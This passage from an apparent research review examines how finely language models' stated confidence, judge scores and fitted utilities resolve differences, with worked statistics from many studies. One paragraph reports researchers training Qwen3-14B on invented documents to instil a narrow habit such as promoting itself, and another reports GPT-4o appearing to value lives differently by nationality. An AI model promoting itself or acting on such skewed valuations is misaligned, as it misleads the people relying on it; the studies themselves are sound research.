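The entropy of such reports limits how much information they can convey. A reader who expects Gemini to write 100, for example, learns little when it does. The entropy, in bits, is the sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*) over all values, where *p* is the probability that the model writes a given value. It would be 6.66 bits if all 101 values were equally common, and 0 if the model always wrote the same one. The information that a report carries about anything else, such as whether the answer is right, equals the report's entropy minus the entropy that remains once you know that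 other thing. The remaining entropy can't be negative, so the information can't exceed the report's entropy.

Dai and Wang give entropies from 0.95 bits for Gemini to 1.88 for LLaMA-4-Maverick, equivalent to about two and four equally used levels. These figures look too low for the shares in the table. Gemini wrote 100 on 68.4% of questions, its next two most common values on 23.7% and everything else on 7.9%, and the entropy of those three groups alone is about 1.15 bits. If Dai and Wang used natural logarithms instead of base 2, that would explain most of the mismatch, and the range would be about 1.4 to 2.7 bits. The shares and the counts of distinct values still limit every model's entropy to about 3 bits, equivalent to eight equally used levels. That is close to the average of 2.6 bits that Miller found for human absolute judgement, though his figure measures the information that people's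 judgements actually conveyed, and the models' figure is only an upper limit on what theirs could convey.

A model can separate right answers from wrong ones even if its stated confidence values have low entropy. GPT-5.2, for example, gets 81% of its answers right, so identifying the right ones takes only 0.70 bits per answer, and two confidence values used perfectly would be enough. But graded confidence is meant to distinguish a 90% chance of being right from a 97% or 99.9% chance, which takes more than two values.

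The clustering seems to come largely from the models' tendency to write round numbers. When Dai and Wang asked for a number from 3 to 38, at least 58% of each model's reports were still multiples of five, although only 7 of the 36 allowed numbers are. Up to 21% of reports fell clearly outside the range. When they raised the bottom of the scale from 0 to 60, the models didn't spread their reports over the new range, and the central 90% of Qwen3-30B's reports covered 3.1% of it.

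### Would a shorter scale be better?

Dai and Wang also compared scales running from 0 to 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. To measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, they used meta-d′, a statistic from research on how well people monitor their own judgements. They counted a report as high if it was above a cut-off. If *H* is the share of right answers with high confidence and *F* is the share of wrong answers with high confidence, then

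meta-d′ = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve. If 84% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones get high confidence, the positions are about 1 and −1, so meta-d′ is 2. If the shares are equal, it is 0. If confidence really follows two bell curves, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, a model that is simply more boastful raises both shares and leaves meta-d′ unchanged.

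The 0–20 scale gave the highest meta-d′ for all six models and for a seventh added as a check. GPT-5.2 scored 1.92 on it, compared with 1.84 on the 0–100 scale and 1.68 on the 0–5 scale. The gain over the 0–100 scale is small. If the two kinds of error are balanced, a meta-d′ of 1.84 means high confidence for 82.1% of right answers and 17.9% of wrong ones, and 1.92 means 83.1% and 16.9%.

Part of the difference between scales may also come from the cut-offs, which Dai and Wang set at 0.9 and 0.95 after converting every scale to run from 0 to 1. On the 0–5 and 0–10 scales, only the top number is above either cut-off. On the 0–20 scale, 19 and 20 are above 0.9, and on the 0–100 scale ten numbers are. The bell-curve assumption is supposed to make the choice of cut-off irrelevant, but reports that cluster on three values do not fit a bell curve well. The result is decent evidence that the 0–100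 scale has no advantage, and weaker evidence that the 0–20 scale is the best.

The best scale probably also depends on the task. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that when models graded answers, their scores agreed best with human scores on a 0–5 scale. That scale was the worst for all seven models in Dai and Wang's test.

### Two levels or 228

Sun and colleagues studied how stating only a few distinct confidence values affects someone who has to set a cut-off. They tested nine models on three sets of yes-or-no questions, which gave 25 usable pairs of model and dataset. They first converted every stated confidence into a probability of "yes". For example, if the question is whether a letter is urgent, the answer "routine, 95%" becomes a 5% probability of "yes". On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, these probabilities scored 0.80 on average at ranking the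 "yes" cases above the "no" cases.

Much of that ranking comes from the answers rather than the stated confidence. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 95% confidence will rank most urgent letters above most routine ones. But the hospital also has to decide which answers to accept without a check. For that decision, a 5% probability that a letter is urgent is equivalent to a 95% probability, because both mean 95% confidence in the answer. When such probabilities are counted as one level, stated confidence gave between 1 and 13 acceptance levels, with a median of 6. In a typical pair, 58% of the cases shared one level.

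For comparison, Sun and colleagues asked each model ten narrower questions about every case. They trained a logistic regression on labelled examples to combine the ten answers into one probability, then calibrated it. The resulting probabilities had as many as 282 distinct levels, with a median of 228.

The contrast is clearest for GPT-4o-mini on a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The model stated only four different probabilities, which reduced to two acceptance levels, so an operator could accept either every answer or only those at the upper level. If 60% of answers were at the upper level, for example, no cut-off would accept the most confident 70%. The combination of ten queries gave 228 levels for the same cases but ranked them almost equally well. It scored 0.966, against 0.963 for the stated confidence, on a measure where 1 is perfect and guessing gets about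 0.65.

The 228 levels are places where an operator could put a cut-off, but the number of degrees of confidence that the score can reliably tell apart may be much smaller. Sun and colleagues counted two values as different if they differed in the fourth decimal place, so even purely random scores would have had nearly 300 levels on their test set of 300 cases. They also tested whether random noise would be just as useful as the ten queries. Adding noise to the stated values left the share of cases an operator could accept unchanged in 17 of 18 pairs. This shows that noise can't replace the ten queries, but it doesn't show that all 228 levels are informative.

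Recalibration can't increase the number of distinct scores a model gives. It applies one function to every score, so cases that start with the same score end with the same score. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds by a constant. If a model states only 85% and 95%, a constant of 2 changes them to 70% and 81%. The new numbers may match the frequency of right answers much better, but there are still only two of them, and they put the cases in the same order.

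Temperature scaling can appear to add levels if someone rounds the scores. Most of the token probabilities that Sun and colleagues collected were above 0.99, where many became identical when rounded to four decimal places. Scaling moved them to a part of the range where they stayed distinct after rounding. It would have added no new cut-offs for an operator who stored the exact values.

More levels didn't reliably improve the ranking either. The combination of ten narrower questions ranked cases better than stated confidence in only four of the 25 pairs, while a similar combination of ten rewordings of the original question did so in nine. Rewordings helped most with weak models, raising Llama-3.1-8B from 0.799 to 0.952 on the sentence task. The narrower questions lowered GPT-4.1-mini from 0.976 to 0.772 on another task. A new score breaks ties, but it also reorders cases that the old score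 had separated. If the old order was good, reordering them can easily do more harm than breaking ties does good.

Asking for more digits made even the first digits less useful. When Sun and colleagues requested confidence to three decimal places, the ranking got worse in all six pairs they tried, and in one pair the ranking score fell from 0.936 to 0.580.

### When models grade other models

Developers often use language models as judges to score the answers of other models or to choose training data. These quality scores are closer to utilities than to credences, and they cluster too. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, gave 12 judges pairs of answers in which one was better according to GPT-4. On a scale from 1 to 10, the better answers often averaged above 8, and some judges gave even the worse ones between 7 and 8. On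 a scale from 1 to 5, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored the better answer higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so it gave both answers the same score in 42.5% of pairs.

A wider scale reduces ties, but by much less than its length suggests. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score 15,406 answers in several formats. On the 0–100 scale, the judges used 33 to 37 different values, mostly multiples of five. Because the judges used some values more often than others, Gondara and colleagues calculated how many equally used levels would give the same chance of a tie between two random answers. A one-in-ten chance, for example, corresponds to ten levels. By this measure, the 0–100 scale was equivalent to 7 to 10 levels, and the 1–5 scale to 3 to 4.

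The choice of scale also changes the scores. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on 13 scales and converted the scores to a 0–100 range. Compared with a 0–5 scale, 14.2% of scores changed by more than 10 points. Some of this is due to rounding, because whole numbers on a 0–5 scale are 20 points apart after conversion. But on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, 81.5% of scores changed by more than 10 points, compared with 16% on a scale from 6 to 7. Presumably the model often gave top answers 7 instead of 7.2, which converts to 80 instead of 100.

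A language model can often tell which of two answers is better even when it gives them the same score. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) used GPT-5 to score 7,000 pairs of answers on a 0–100 scale, and 59.8% of the pairs tied. When GPT-5 compared the two answers directly, with ties allowed, only 3.9% tied. Among the pairs with tied scores whose reference scores differed, the direct comparison favoured the answer with the higher reference score 78.5% of the time. This rate rose from 66.3% for small gaps in quality to 94.1% for large ones, as Thurstone's model of noisy judgement would predict.

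Direct comparison introduces a bias towards whichever answer comes first or second. Suppose the judge sees answer A first and prefers it by *q* + *b*, where *q* is the real difference in quality and *b* is a bias towards the first position. When the answers swap places, A's advantage becomes *q* − *b*. If *q* is smaller than *b*, the judge picks whichever answer comes first both times and so contradicts itself. The bias therefore works like one of Luce's thresholds, but unlike a true threshold, it can be removed if the judge states how much it prefers an answer, because the average of the two results is *q*. Gondara and colleagues found that some judges favoured the first position and others the second. When one of their judges compared an answer with an identical copy, it called a tie only 42.3% of the time.

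Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested four small open models that compared pairs of passages by how well they answered a search query. On 24% to 45% of pairs, the models contradicted themselves when the order of the passages was reversed. They contradicted themselves on nearly a third of pairs even when one passage was among the best and the other was irrelevant, and the rate rose as the passages became closer in quality. When a model gave the same answer in both orders, it was right 85% to 93% of the time. The token probabilities were of little use for detecting contradictions, because in about three quarters of them the model had put more than 95% on its choice in both orders.

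### Corrections that cost resolution

Judges also favour answers that look well sourced. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) showed GPT-5.5 pairs of answers with the same content, one of which had citations added. On one dataset, it preferred the cited version 85.8% of the time. The usual remedy is to tell the judge to ignore citations and formatting, and Zhao and colleagues tested what else this instruction changes.

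They built 100 pairs in which both answers reached the correct conclusion, but the plain answer gave all the supporting steps and the cited answer left out or weakened one. Two people judged the pairs independently, and both preferred the plain answer in 91. The model judges then got increasingly strict instructions. When told to put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the plain answer 71.5% of the time and called a tie 28.5%, while DeepSeek V4-Flash called a tie 21% of the time. Under the strictest instruction, which required ties, GPT-5.5 chose the plain answer only 2% of the time. The model judges still picked the correct answer at least 93% of the time when the other was clearly wrong, so a check on easy cases would have missed how often they failed to choose the better-supported answer.

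The strictest instruction mostly shows that judges do what they are told. The milder one may show the same, because two correct answers are arguably equal for a judge that puts correctness first. Still, a developer who adds such an instruction to remove a bias probably doesn't intend to change what the judge measures.

A tie is correct if the content of the two options is identical. Zhao and colleagues also had 100 pairs that differed so slightly that at least one of the two people called a tie in 96 of them, and a judge's tie on those pairs seems fair. A tie shows a loss of resolution only when people can reliably see a difference.

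A two-step procedure recovered most of the lost resolution. The model first rewrote each answer as a standard record of its conclusion, its supporting steps and anything missing, leaving out citations, and then compared the records. All five judges chose the better answer at least 96.5% of the time. But the procedure cost over five times as much as a single call, and part of the judging happens in the first step, when the model notes which steps are missing.

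### Orderly magnitudes, unreliable comparisons

If a judge's written scores can hide distinctions it can make, its internal state may contain finer values than those scores. Girrbach and colleagues trained simple classifiers to estimate quality from a model's internal activity, and for some models the classifiers produced better rankings than the written scores did. But a model may have an orderly internal scale and not use it to compare things.

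Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, studied how small models, mainly Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, represent number, duration and distance. A model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, and Cacioli measured how far apart these lists were for different magnitudes. Weber's law of proportional thresholds would lead one to expect logarithmic spacing, in which 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200. Both models had roughly logarithmic spacing for all three kinds of magnitude, in every layer that Cacioli had chosen in advance.

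The models then had to say which of two quantities was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". Llama was right 75.2% of the time when the larger quantity was 5% bigger, and 89.2% when it was three times as big. Cacioli estimated that Llama needed a difference of about 20% to tell two quantities apart, with a margin of error from 4% to 36%, and that Mistral needed 53%. Llama's estimate is within the human range, but the resemblance is loose, because a person with a 20% threshold would almost never get a threefold difference wrong. With durations and distances, both models were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

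The models may have failed with durations and distances because they didn't convert the units correctly. Comparing "1 year" with "200 days" takes arithmetic as well as a sense of size, and the models represented the same duration differently in different units. Cacioli planned a version with a single unit but didn't run it. In another experiment, which is harder to explain away, changing Llama's internal activity along the direction of magnitude shifted its choices slightly when the change was made in an early layer, but had almost no effect in the later layer where the logarithmic spacing was clearest. Llama's comparisons apparently didn't depend on its most orderly scale, though the magnitude might affect them in some way that this kind of change can't reveal. The models are also small and date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about what current systems can compare.

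### Confidence as readiness to commit

Stated confidence may also track a model's willingness to give an answer more closely than the chance that the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an average AUROC gap of 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, question set and wording. For token probabilities, the average gap was indistinguishable from zero.

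The gap alone proves little, because it could arise even if a model's stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of whether it is right. If the model withheld an answer whenever that estimate was below 60, the estimate would predict perfectly whether the model answers, but would predict correctness only roughly. To rule this out, Kumaran removed from stated confidence everything that the token probabilities could predict. In the four models that answered without first reasoning at length, the remainder still predicted whether the model answered, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, which is about chance.

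This test works only if the token probabilities capture nearly all of the evidence about correctness. In those four models, they separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.51 to 0.68. In models that reason at length, the probability of the final answer misses much of the uncertainty in the reasoning, and stated confidence predicted correctness better in four of seven comparisons. These models showed the same gap between predicting the choice and predicting correctness, but the argument that the gap reflects something other than evidence is weaker for them. Dai and Wang's models also separated right from wrong answers much better, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.88, on questions they found easier.

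Kumaran found a similar pattern inside one model, Gemma 4. A simple classifier used the model's internal activity just after it had answered, before it had any instruction about withholding answers. The classifier predicted whether the model would later withhold its answer with an AUROC of about 0.94, compared with 0.66 for predicting whether the answer was correct. If that holds more widely, a letter marked 95% and one marked 90% may differ mainly in how readily the model would stand by its answer. A finer scale would then show the hospital that readiness in more detail, but would not necessarily predict the model's mistakes any better.

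## Utility values inferred from an AI system's choices

Developers who don't trust a model's written scores can look at its choices instead. When language models graded answers, direct comparisons revealed distinctions that did not appear in their written scores. Researchers now use comparisons to estimate how much a model values almost anything, from owning a kayak to reducing global poverty. These estimates are expressed as utilities, and the fitting program determines how many decimals they have.

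### From choices to numbers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, set out a method that several later studies have copied:

1. Write a list of outcomes. Theirs had 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%".
2. Show the model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and ask which it would prefer. It may answer only "A" or "B".
3. Ask the same question ten times, then swap the two outcomes and ask again.
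4. Work out how often the model chose each outcome, averaging over the two orders.
5. Fit Thurstone's model of noisy judgement, by searching for the mean and the spread of each outcome's utility that best reproduce the choice rates.
6. Check the fitted utilities against pairs left out of the fit.

Suppose a model chooses between a kayak and $10 twenty times. It picks the kayak in nine of the ten trials that list the kayak first and five of the ten that list it second, for an overall rate of 70%. If each option's utility has a standard deviation of 1, Thurstone's formula puts the kayak's mean utility 0.74 above that of the $10. With only 20 answers, though, the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%, so these answers alone are compatible with a gap of about 0 to 1.8.

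The fit improves when it combines many pairs. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, Mazeika and colleagues query only some of them. They start with a random selection in which each outcome is paired with the same number of others, then add pairs of outcomes that have close estimated utilities and few comparisons so far.

Mazeika and colleagues applied the method to 23 models and found that a single utility function described the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Its predictions for held-out pairs were more accurate for larger models, and the largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of triples. Some of the gain in accuracy probably comes from larger models being more decisive, because a prediction counted as right if it matched the outcome that the model chose more often. If a model picks the higher-utility outcome in each pair only 60% of the time,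 even predictions based on its true utilities would match the majority of 20 answers for only about 81% of pairs. A model that picks the higher-utility outcome 95% of the time will look more coherent even if its underlying order is no more consistent.

This measure of accuracy also tests only the order of the utilities, because a predicted rate of 51% counts the same as one of 99%. Gambles test the distances between utilities better. The utility fitted to an even chance of $100 or nothing should be halfway between the utilities fitted to $100 and to nothing. Mazeika and colleagues found that the average discrepancy shrank as models became more capable, even for events whose probabilities the models had to estimate themselves. The distances therefore seem to be somewhat informative in the more capable models, though the discrepancy hasn't disappeared.

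### What a fitted decimal means

A fitted utility, like any cardinal utility, has no natural zero or unit. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), the researchers fitted separate utilities to a model's default character and to six others it played, such as an evil one and a lazy one, and had to rescale each set before comparing them. The characters also preferred different things, so a utility of 1.37 is meaningful only for a particular character and scale.

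A gap between two utilities predicts a choice rate only if we also know the spread of each outcome. In Mazeika and colleagues' fits, every outcome has its own spread. A gap of 0.1 predicts a choice rate of 76% for the outcome with the higher utility if both spreads are 0.1, but 53% if both are 1.

The spread describes how much the model's answers vary, and it stays the same however many questions a researcher asks. It is easy to confuse with an error bar, which describes how far a fitted mean may be from the value that unlimited questions would give and shrinks as the researcher collects more answers.

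*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) gives enough detail to estimate the error in its fitted utilities. The study asked GPT-5.1 to choose between 144 descriptions of how an AI system might teach, ten times for each of the 10,296 possible pairs, which took 102,960 calls to the model. Each pair's choice rate moves in steps of 0.1 and has a standard error of about 0.16 near even odds. The combined fit is much more precise, because every description takes part in 1,430 comparisons. If every description had a spread of 1 and every pair were nearly an even match, the gap between two fitted utilities would have a standard error of about 0.07, or a 95% margin of about ±0.13. The first decimal place of a gap would then be borderline reliable, and the second would be mostly noise. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 4.5 million calls, even in this ideal case. Real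 margins are wider, because lopsided pairs provide less information.

Autenrieth's fitted utilities matched the direction of GPT-5.1's preference in 92.79% of pairs, which leaves about 740 pairs where they didn't.

Large utility gaps are as hard to measure from an AI system's choices as in any other noisy comparison. If the system gives the same answer 20 times out of 20, the gap is probably more than 1.5 noise units, but the answers don't show how much more.

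The unit also depends on the model's settings. Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, divides the log-odds. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 turns a 73% choice into an 88% choice, which doubles the gap on the Bradley-Terry scale although the model hasn't changed. Mazeika and colleagues report correlations above 0.99 between utilities fitted at different temperatures. This is good evidence that the relative positions are stable, but the correlation would be just as high if every gap had doubled.

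Further training can also change the unit. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, trained the open model Qwen3-14B on invented documents intended to give it one narrow habit, such as promoting itself. They then refitted its utilities for 500 items. Its average decisiveness fell from 65.3 to 33.4 on a scale from 0 (a coin toss) to 100 (certainty). Those averages correspond to choosing the preferred item about 83% and 67% of the time, or to utility gaps of 1.3 and 0.6 noise units. Using the old utilities for the new model would therefore overestimate how firmly it prefers one item to another.

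### One ordering or several

A single fit assumes that the model has one set of utilities and that its answers scatter around them. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this assumption on seven open-weight models. The models had to say which of two cities was larger, which of two isotopes had the longer half-life, which of two jokes was funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. Each task had 50 items, and the models saw all 1,225 pairs in both orders and with four wordings.

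The test uses strong stochastic transitivity. If an agent picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, this property requires it to pick A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. With rates of 70% and 80%, for example, it must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Choices based on a single set of utilities always have this property if the noise is independent and equally large for every item, because the utility gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps.

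Chawla and colleagues measured how far the choice rates fell short of this requirement, averaged over triples of items. For comparison, they simulated answers from a single ordering with noise. They used each item's average win rate as its score and let the chance of winning be any increasing function of the difference in scores, to avoid assuming a particular shape for the noise. The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every combination of model and task, and holding the wording and order fixed didn't remove the excess. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it would sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

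This is strong evidence against one ordering with equal, independent noise, but weaker evidence against the model Mazeika and colleagues fitted, in which some outcomes are noisier than others. Suppose A has a mean of 2 and a spread of 3, while B and C have means of 1 and 0 and spreads of 0.1. The agent will pick B over C practically every time, but A over C only 75% of the time, which violates strong stochastic transitivity. But unequal noise can't explain a reliable circle like the one with the athlete, because the agent still picks the option with the higher mean more often in each pair.

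The violations also varied greatly in size. Qwen 3.6 35B's median excess on city populations was detectable but only 0.0002, while OLMo 3 7B's median excess on the car dilemmas was 0.0924.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several orderings and uses one of them for each answer. In their mixture model, ordering *k* comes up with probability π_k. The model then guesses at random with probability α_k, and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry rule with that ordering's utilities θ_k. The chance of choosing item *i* over item *j* is

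P(*i* over *j*) = Σ_k π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) L(θ_ik − θ_jk)],

where L(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns a gap into a probability. The fit allows up to five orderings. Some of them may hardly ever come up, so Chawla and colleagues report an effective number, which is 2 for two equally common orderings and close to 1 if one dominates.

| Model | Car dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
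| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64 | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Across all seven models, one ordering was enough in eight of the 28 combinations. The highest counts are doubtful because the method recovered up to four orderings well from simulated data but did worse with five. The fit for DeepSeek's jokes also converged poorly.

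A model's choices can fit a single ordering even when its judgement is poor. Chawla and colleagues suspect that some models know so little about half-lives that they fall back on one uninformative ranking.

The mixture model usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering did, with the largest gains for the car dilemmas and half-lives. This supports the idea of several orderings, but that idea doesn't explain every result. Gemma 4 31B violated strong stochastic transitivity on the car dilemmas, where the mixture model needed only one ordering. Either those violations have another source, such as unequal noise, or the test rejects a single ordering too readily. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could look like extra orderings, and that nobody has confirmed the orderings by other means, such as examining the models' reasoning.

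If a model has several preference orderings, its average utilities may not describe any of them. Suppose it ranks three options X-Y-Z half the time and Z-Y-X the other half. It will choose each option over each of the others 50% of the time, so a single fit will give all three the same utility, and asking more questions will only shrink the error bars. Yet the model is never indifferent between the options. If it could choose from all three at once, it would pick X or Z and never Y, whereas the fit predicts it would pick each a third of the time.

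In one of Chawla and colleagues' factual tasks, for example, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks Denver third out of 50 cities in two of its orderings, which together come up 41% of the time, and 41st in its most common ordering. Denver is the 19th-largest city in the United States. Averaging Denver's ranks would probably give a more accurate result than any of the three orderings, but the average would predict the model's next answer poorly.

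### Rankings of seven moral principles

Averages can also make a model's preferences look more orderly than they are, as Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Do large language models rank moral values?*. They gave five models pairs of short stories, each about someone violating one of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty or not causing physical harm, and asked which violation was morally worse. Six levels of severity and two orders of presentation made 12 sets of stories per model and 60 in total. The researchers didn't need to repeat the questions, because they read the probability of each answer from the model's token probabilities, before the model could do any reasoning.

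| What a set needs to pass | Sets that passed |
|---|---|
| One ordering of the principles matches the more likely answer in all 21 pairs | 36 of 60 |
| One ordering matches, with a probability of at least 0.9 in every pair | 8 of 60 |
| Some mixture of orderings reproduces all the probabilities | 13 of 60 |

Random choices would pass the first test only 0.24% of the time, since 5,040 of the roughly 2.1 million possible patterns of answers fit an ordering of the options. The models' choices are therefore far from random. GPT-5.2 did best, passing the first test in ten of its 12 sets and the second in six.

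But when Wasson and colleagues swapped which story came first, the ranking or the pattern of violations changed in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, the swap moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second least bad in Grok's ranking. This is a demanding comparison because a change in a single pair can alter the ranking, but Grok's change was much larger.

When each model's 12 sets were averaged, four of the five models passed both the first test and the mixture test. Those four ranked the violations almost identically, with physical harm as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking didn't match any of the 12 separate sets. Gemini's average passed the mixture test, even though all 12 of its separate sets had failed it.

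Wasson and colleagues call the averaged ranking an artifact, but it could also be a real but weak tendency that appears once biases towards the first or second story cancel out. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders for this reason. Testing whether the averaged ranking predicts choices about new stories would help decide between these explanations. Among the 36 sets that had an ordering, physical harm came first or second in 28, and authority and loyalty took the bottom two places in 20. The middle of the ranking was much less stable, so the ranking looks more like two or three rough levels than seven distinct ranks.

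Any mixture of Bradley-Terry models must pass the mixture test, so Chawla and colleagues' model couldn't exactly reproduce the 47 sets that failed, however many orderings it allowed. The two studies may conflict less than this suggests, because Chawla and colleagues pooled both orders of presentation, while each of Wasson and colleagues' sets used only one. A bias towards one position could therefore have caused some of the failures. Probabilities taken directly from a model also have no sampling error, so presumably even a tiny deviation counts as a failure.

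### Changing the question

Other critics say that an apparent preference may be a product of how the researcher asks. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries. In another experiment, models rated cover letters written to express different cultural values. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed their apparent preferences on three of six cultural dimensions.

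Khan and colleagues also challenged one of the best-known results in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To get such exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of *N* lives in each country,

U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

and worked out which numbers of lives had equal utility. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a). Suppose *a* is 0.2 and each outcome has a spread of 1. A tenfold exchange rate then needs a gap of only 0.46, and GPT-4o would choose one Japanese life over one American life just 63% of the time. Those values are only for illustration, but they show how a dramatic exchange rate can come from a modest tilt in the choices.

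When Khan and colleagues let GPT-4o answer "No preference", it gave that answer in every comparison between 11 countries. It favoured some countries over others again once they removed that option.

Mazeika and colleagues have a partial reply. They found that a model with no clear preference often gives the same letter whichever outcome comes first, so its choice rate averages 50% across the two orders. Treating such answers as indifference made the fitted utilities predict held-out choices better across many models. If GPT-4o valued all the countries equally, its forced choices should therefore have balanced out too. Khan and colleagues also asked in both orders, and found that they didn't. The model may have learned that "No preference" is the proper answer to questions about nationality. Even so, the imbalance disappears whenever the model can decline to choose, so it is poor evidence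 that the model would sacrifice ten Americans to save one Japanese person.

The two groups disagree less about the effect of wording. Mazeika and colleagues refitted the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with other phrasings and labels, and in the middle of long programming tasks. The utilities stayed strongly correlated across these conditions. Khan and colleagues accept that preferences may be stable in some narrow settings. In Mazeika and colleagues' checks, the models still had to choose between two outcomes, whereas Khan and colleagues changed the kind of answer the model could give.

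A strong correlation between wordings across 500 outcomes is weak evidence that close pairs are in the right order. The list includes both receiving $10 and an asteroid devastating the Earth, and any sensible wording will give those two very different utilities. Suppose the true utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and each wording shifts every utility by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. The utilities from two wordings will have a correlation of 0.96. But each wording will have a 36% chance of reversing two outcomes whose true utilities differ by 0.1, and repeating the same wording won't correct the error. Error bars should therefore include the variation between wordings as well as between repeated answers.

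### Preferences and effort

Fitted utilities would be more useful if they predicted what a model does outside the questionnaire. Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence that they do. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Those answers are still choices between outcomes, whereas *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, June 2026) examines whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer.

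One study fitted utilities to the choices of seven models in four domains: policies, and lives saved grouped by religion, by nationality and by animal species. All 28 fits predicted more than 85% of held-out choices, and the average was 94.4%. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. Each model was told that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, which came from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. A panel of three language models compared 8,400 pairs of entries without seeing which outcomes they would fund.

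Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and writing task showed a reliable effect. The models could have done better, because urging them to make an effort produced entries that won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. Telling a model it was "world-class" instead of "skilled" gave a win rate of 61.2%. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached.

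These comparisons make it hard to blame the result on insensitive judges or on models that were already doing their best. The outcomes also came from opposite ends of each ranking, so smaller differences in utility are even less likely to affect effort. The utilities can still be meaningful, because a model trained to do good work whoever benefits, as developers want, could prefer one outcome and still write equally well for both. Zhou and Ackerman mention earlier research in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals. For now, the safest use of a fitted utility is to predict more choices of the kind that produced it.

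### The margin needed for a prediction

An observer who knows an agent's utilities exactly may still be unable to predict its choices in a new setting, because those choices also depend on its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how large a difference in utility the observer needs to predict a choice. They consider an agent that maximises expected utility and has learned the results of its actions in a familiar setting. The observer sees those results but not the agent's beliefs about how the world works. Several sets of beliefs may fit everything the observer has seen but lead to different choices in the new setting. The observer can rule out an action only if some alternative is better under all of them.

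Bellot and colleagues assume that a bounded agent notices a difference in expected utility only if it exceeds a threshold λ, as in Luce's account of the coffee drinker. The alternative must then be better by more than λ under every view of the world that fits the evidence.

In one example, a medical AI system chooses between two drugs, and utility is 1 if the treatment works and 0 if it doesn't. In the 40% of patients whose blood pressure is at a certain level, the first drug always works and the second works half the time. The system then moves to a hospital where another medicine puts every patient's blood pressure at that level. The observer can't rule out the system choosing either drug there, because the observer has never seen how the other 60% would respond at that level, and the system might believe that only the second drug would help them. In that case, the first drug's advantage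 in the system's view could be as low as 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.4.

More generally, suppose a share *s* of patients already had that blood pressure, and the two drugs worked for fractions *p* and *q* of them. In the worst case, the system believes that the first drug would fail for everyone else and the second would always work. The smallest possible advantage of the first drug is then *s*(*p* − *q*) − (1 − *s*). For this to exceed λ, the observed difference must satisfy

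*p* − *q* > (λ + 1 − *s*)/*s*.

| Share of patients already at that blood pressure | Difference needed if λ = 0 | Difference needed if λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | above 0 | above 0.05 |
| 99% | above 0.01 | above 0.06 |
| 90% | above 0.11 | above 0.17 |
| 60% | above 0.67 | above 0.75 |
| 40% | impossible | impossible |

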